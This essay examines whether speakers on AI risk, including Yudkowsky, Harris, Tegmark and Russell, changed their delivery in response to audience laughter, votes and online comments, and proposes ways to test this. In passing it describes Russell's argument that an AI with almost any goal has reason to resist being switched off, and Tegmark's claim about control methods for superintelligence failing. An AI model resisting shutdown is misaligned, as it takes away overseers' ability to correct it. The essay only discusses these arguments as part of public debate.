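Comments contain opinions, but only from the tiny share of viewers who write them. Suppose a million people watch a talk, and 800,000 like it and 200,000 dislike it. If 0.05 per cent of those who like it and 0.3 per cent of those who dislike it leave a comment, the page will have 400 favourable comments and 600 hostile ones. A reader who judged by the comments would conclude that most viewers disliked the talk, although 80 per cent of them liked it.

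More comments wouldn't remove the imbalance, just as more emailed votes wouldn't have at the Munk Debate. Commenters also read each other, and an early joke about the speaker can set the tone for hundreds of replies. Comments are most useful for finding the different ways people can interpret a reaction, such as the laughter during Yudkowsky's talk. To find out how many viewers share each interpretation, a pollster would have to show the recording to a representative sample and ask them.

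## Testing whether speakers adapted to their audiences

If laughter, applause or a lost vote changed how speakers presented AI risk, recordings of their later talks should show it. So far the evidence supports very few claims that a speaker adapted, mostly because the talks people would want to compare differ in too many other ways.

The best evidence would be two recordings of the same speaker giving similar talks before and after a particular audience reaction, with a change in delivery that makes sense as a response. An explanation from the speaker would make the case much stronger. If a speaker talks through laughter in one lecture, waits for it to finish in the next, and then tells an interviewer that people had complained about missing half her sentences, we could be fairly confident that the first audience caused the change. Without the interview, we couldn't rule out that she just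 had more time in the second lecture.

Several other things could cause the same change. The format may differ, as when a speaker moves from a hall to a podcast and no longer has to pause for laughter. A coach may have worked on the speaker's delivery, or the speaker may have had months to prepare instead of the few days Yudkowsky had before TED. Events in AI are the hardest cause to rule out, since a speaker may sound graver in 2026 than in 2023 simply because the systems have become more powerful. A comparison with another speaker who gave talks over the same period but never got the reaction can help. If both became graver, events in AI are a likelier cause than the audience.

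Chance matters as well, because nobody tells the same number of jokes every time. If we count the jokes in one talk before the reaction and one after it, the later talk has about an even chance of containing more, even if the speaker hasn't changed at all. With three talks before and three after, the chance that every later talk has more jokes than every earlier one is only 1 in 20. (There are 20 ways to choose three talks out of six, and only one of them picks the three with the most jokes.)

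For each talk, a listener should note how long the speaker paused after each joke, how many jokes got a laugh, and whether the speaker waited for the laugh to end, talked through it or commented on it. The listener should also note requests for a show of hands, because they let a speaker find out what the audience thinks and adjust during the talk.

### Preparing for a reaction

Some speakers prepare for a reaction before they face the audience. At 0:32, almost two minutes before the first marked laugh, Harris told his audience that most of them would find his subject "kind of cool". His comparison with famine depends on that prediction, so he must have planned it. At 4:05 he predicted that the danger would seem far-fetched to many of them, then listed three assumptions and challenged doubters to say which was wrong.

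Harris could have learned to expect these responses from earlier audiences. But he included himself among the people who find the subject fun, so he may just have been describing his own feelings.

The spacing of his jokes also looks planned. After the Justin Bieber joke at 2:20, more than four and a half minutes pass without a marked laugh while he sets out the argument. From 6:57 to 12:36, he never goes more than two minutes without one. He also used jokes to lead into serious points. After saying that a world without work could be like Burning Man, he said, "Now, that might sound pretty good," and went on to mass unemployment and starvation. This shift works best if the audience has just enjoyed imagining a life of leisure.

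Bostrom had done the same things in an earlier TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He began by admitting that some people find his colleagues' ideas "science fiction-y, far out there, crazy". He then invited the audience to look at "the modern human condition", and the transcript marks laughter. The words contain no joke, so he was probably showing a picture. Joking early and acknowledging disbelief may therefore be habits of TED speakers, or of anyone introducing a strange subject, rather than something Harris learned from a particular audience.

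The Munk Debate offers a better way to separate planning from improvisation, because Griffiths, the moderator, interviewed all four debaters beforehand and asked how they intended to argue. Munk Debates released the interviews as a podcast, and The Hub published a transcript, so anyone can compare the debaters' plans with what they did on stage. An argument that appears in both was probably prepared. One that appears only on stage may be a response to the opponents or the audience, though the debater may also have left it out of the interview.

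### Dealing with a reaction on stage

In his chicken jokes, Harris apologises for the animal's position on the scale, as if he were handling a mistake. The video can show whether the mistake was scripted. If the chicken moves on the screen when he says "Sorry", someone must have prepared the second position before the talk, so the mistake was part of the script. If he only points to where the chicken should have been, the mistake may have been real.

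His next line, that there was no reason to make the talk more depressing than necessary, is harder to classify. He may have planned it as an explanation for moving the chicken, or thought of it while people were laughing. A rehearsal recording or a draft of the script would help show which.

Yudkowsky almost certainly planned the last line of his talk, "Thank you for coming to my brief TED talk." He added "brief" to a well-known catchphrase, recalling his opening remark that he had no slides and six minutes (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). The line would have worked however the audience had behaved, so it isn't evidence that he was responding to them.

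Yudkowsky probably improvised the comic face he pulled in the interview, because the joke depended on deliberately misunderstanding the host's question. He could have used a similar joke elsewhere, though, and this recording alone can't settle that. The face came before the laugh. Afterwards the host returned to the question, and Yudkowsky gave a technical answer about how training might give an AI strange goals. The exchange therefore gives little evidence of how he responds to laughter.

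Tegmark may provide a clearer example from the Munk Debate. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-generated summary, he began his rebuttal by noting that 67 per cent of the audience already considered AI an existential threat, and asked for extraordinary evidence that it wasn't one. He couldn't have known the figure before the opening vote, so he was using the result as an argument within an hour of it. The summary gets names wrong and often doesn't identify the speaker, so anyone citing this should first check his words on the recording.

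The same summary suggests that the debaters couldn't learn much from the applause. The moderator asked the audience to clap when a speaker's countdown clock reached zero, so applause at that point may only have meant that time was up.

### Yudkowsky before and after TED

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and events around the book are the obvious place to look for changes since Yudkowsky's TED talk. A useful recording would show Yudkowsky himself in front of an audience, with the audience sound intact. Most podcast interviews are unsuitable because only the host is there to laugh. Soares's 2026 talk at Harvard doesn't help either, because he could be calmer or funnier than Yudkowsky was at TED without Yudkowsky having changed.

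Earlier recordings matter just as much. In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person whether AI could improve itself very quickly, and a book by the two of them includes the transcript. If Yudkowsky already paused for laughs then, he wouldn't have learned to do it in 2025 from TED, where he had little time. The transcript may show his jokes, but timing the pauses would require the recording.

Some viewers thought he had already changed by the time he spoke at TED. One said the talk was much better than his other appearances and credited the short format and TED's editing and coaching. The same viewer later added that he had sounded condescending in every other presentation the viewer had seen, but not in this one. The improvement may well be real, but the viewer was guessing about the coaching, and a speaker has few chances to sound impatient in six minutes of prepared text. Comparing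 the interview after the talk with earlier interviews of about the same length would be a better test.

Yudkowsky has explained one change himself, but it was in what he proposed, not in his delivery. In late March 2023 *Time* magazine published his call for an international halt to large AI training runs. In a podcast interview the next day, he said he had thought governments very unlikely to agree to a halt, but proposed it because friends kept telling him that people outside the tech industry saw it differently. He was adapting to an audience, but this happened before the TED talk, and he was responding to his friends' reports rather than to laughter or applause.

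### Tegmark in 2023 and 2025

Tegmark's side lost the Munk Debate by a few points, at least by the organisers' count. In November 2025 he debated Dean Ball, who had helped write the US government's AI Action Plan, on the podcast *Doom Debates*. The table compares the two debates. Its source for the later one is Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, which includes a transcript.

| | Munk Debate, June 2023 | Debate with Ball, November 2025 | Possible reason for the difference |
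|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | AI research and development poses an existential threat | Ban superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Organisers' choice |
| Audience | A full hall that voted | None in the room | Format |
| Tegmark's opening | Growing destructive power of technology, from rocks to nuclear weapons | Safety rules for sandwiches, medicines, cars and aeroplanes | The later motion was about policy |
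| Probabilities | He kept asking his opponents for theirs | The host asked both debaters | The question is a regular feature of the show |
| Size of the risk | "Not zero percent" | Over 90 per cent without regulation | A different question, and new research |
| Learning from mistakes | Works for weaker technologies but not for superhuman AI | The same argument, about half an hour in | No difference |

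The change in how he talked about probabilities looks most like a response to criticism, since a viewer of the Munk Debate had complained that he kept asking for them. In 2025 he answered the question when the host asked it. But the show uses "What's your P(doom)?" as a catchphrase, so he had no need to raise it himself. He also continued to question his opponent, asking Ball whether the US should close the FDA, which approves medicines, and whom a company would compensate "if we're all extinct".

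The difference between Tegmark's "not zero" in 2023 and his "over 90 per cent" in 2025 is even less useful as evidence of adaptation, because he was making different claims. *Munk Debate on AI*, a short commentary on the 2023 debate, points out that the two sides were barely arguing about the motion, since Tegmark claimed only that the risk wasn't zero and LeCun called it negligible. Tegmark's claim was the least he needed to show to win. The 2025 figure was his estimate of the chance of losing control of superintelligence if companies could legally release it without meeting any safety standard. To support it, he said that he and three graduate students had calculated how often a popular method for controlling superintelligence would fail, and that it failed 92 per cent of the time in their most optimistic scenario.

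The comparison with medicines wasn't new either. Someone at the Munk Debate had argued that AI companies, like drug companies, should have to prove their products safe before selling them, though Video Highlight doesn't name the person.

Tegmark changed course during the debate with Ball. When Ball objected that any ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, Tegmark replied that the law could set safety standards without defining it, and he spent much of the debate defending that idea. Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark hadn't spent much time on the ban itself. Tegmark was responding to his opponent, so the Munk vote isn't needed to explain the change.

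Tegmark also said that many people he spoke to in Congress thought the only choice was between more AI and less, whereas he wanted them to distinguish controllable tools from superintelligence. He didn't say whether those conversations were why he now stressed the distinction, but an interviewer could easily ask him. To find out whether the Munk audience affected him, we would need a recording of a later debate about existential risk in front of another voting audience.

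Comparing Ball's debates would run into the same problem with format. Boeree, in *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy*, describes an event at which the two men first debated in the usual way, then had to make the best case for each other's views and attack their own. If Ball sounds more generous there than he did with Tegmark, the most likely reason is that the organiser's format required it. Boeree called the format experimental and asked viewers what they thought of it, so it would be fairly easy to trace any later change in the format to the audience.

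### Following one joke

Tracking a single joke avoids some of these difficulties because the words stay nearly the same. Stuart Russell has told audiences for years that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The joke is also an argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

Someone could collect recordings of Russell telling the joke, order them by date, and measure the pause before "dead", the length of the laugh and the time before he speaks again. If laughter once drowned out his next sentence and he waited for it to end in later talks, he probably learned to do so from the audience's reaction. A gradual change would be weaker evidence, because people get better at telling a joke through practice alone. Keeping the joke for years doesn't prove that he kept it for the laughs, since it also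 explains the point very briefly. It would be better evidence if he dropped the joke after an audience failed to laugh.

Tegmark's remark that the US has more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence would suit the same test. He used it twice in the debate with Ball, who replied that the country overregulates sandwiches. That debate had no live audience, so a recording of Tegmark making the remark in front of one would be more useful.

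### What viewers advised

Viewers of both events gave the speakers plenty of advice. One viewer of the TED talk wanted people to stop using "paperclip maximizer", a term for an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. The viewer thought the name made the danger sound like a joke, and suggested using a goal that people value instead. The viewer also wanted to drop "squiggle maximizer", a variant of the same idea. Yudkowsky had talked about an AI that wants "tiny molecular squiggles" in the interview after his talk, so a simple test is to search his later transcripts for "squiggles". If the word disappears, he may have taken the advice or found a better example himself.

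Advice on Yudkowsky's manner was less consistent. One viewer thought he had seemed anxious and overwhelmed, and wanted eye contact, a slow, deep voice and a calm or grieving tone. Another recommended a stern, authoritative tone. A third thought he was at his best when he sounded sincerely angry. Because the advice varied so much, a later shift toward any of these styles could be interpreted as a response to criticism.

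The writer who counted the hands behind the stage at the Munk Debate thought that Bengio and Tegmark should have directly answered familiar rules of thumb, such as the claim that people have always been afraid of new technology. Tegmark did much the same in 2025. Ball argued that people have always used technologies to improve those same technologies, such as computers to design better computers, and that the process had never run out of control. Tegmark replied that humans had always been part of the process. His answer fits the writer's advice but isn't evidence that he followed it, because he had already used his opening statement in 2023 to argue that the usual approach of fixing problems as they arise would fail for superhuman AI.

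The same writer suggested pairing speakers who differ, such as Bengio and Yudkowsky, because a more extreme partner can make a moderate speaker sound reasonable. *Munk Debate on AI* suggested nearly the opposite for the other side, replacing Mitchell, who was generally sceptical, with a second speaker who, like LeCun, thought advanced AI could easily be made safe. Both suggestions are reasonable, since the first aims to win votes and the second to get a more interesting argument. They are mostly advice for organisers, who choose the speakers.

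A speaker who took any of this advice would be responding to online critics, not to the audience in the hall. Most of these critics had watched a recording and already followed the subject closely, so their advice is a poor guide to what newcomers in the audience needed.

The viewer who attributed the TED ovation to Yudkowsky's sincerity disagreed that he needed more polish. The viewer argued that nobody expects a scientist warning of a disaster to be a skilled performer, and that a smoother speaker might seem to be promoting himself. An experienced speaker might even have to hide some skill to get the same reception, the viewer thought. The viewer suggested giving a platform to both polished communicators and unpolished experts.

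The person who had called Yudkowsky a poor public speaker largely accepted this, but still thought that he should avoid sounding hostile in conversation.

 

To test whether a lack of polish helps, actors could give polished and unpolished versions of the same talk to randomly chosen audiences. The audiences would then rate the speaker's sincerity and the danger separately.
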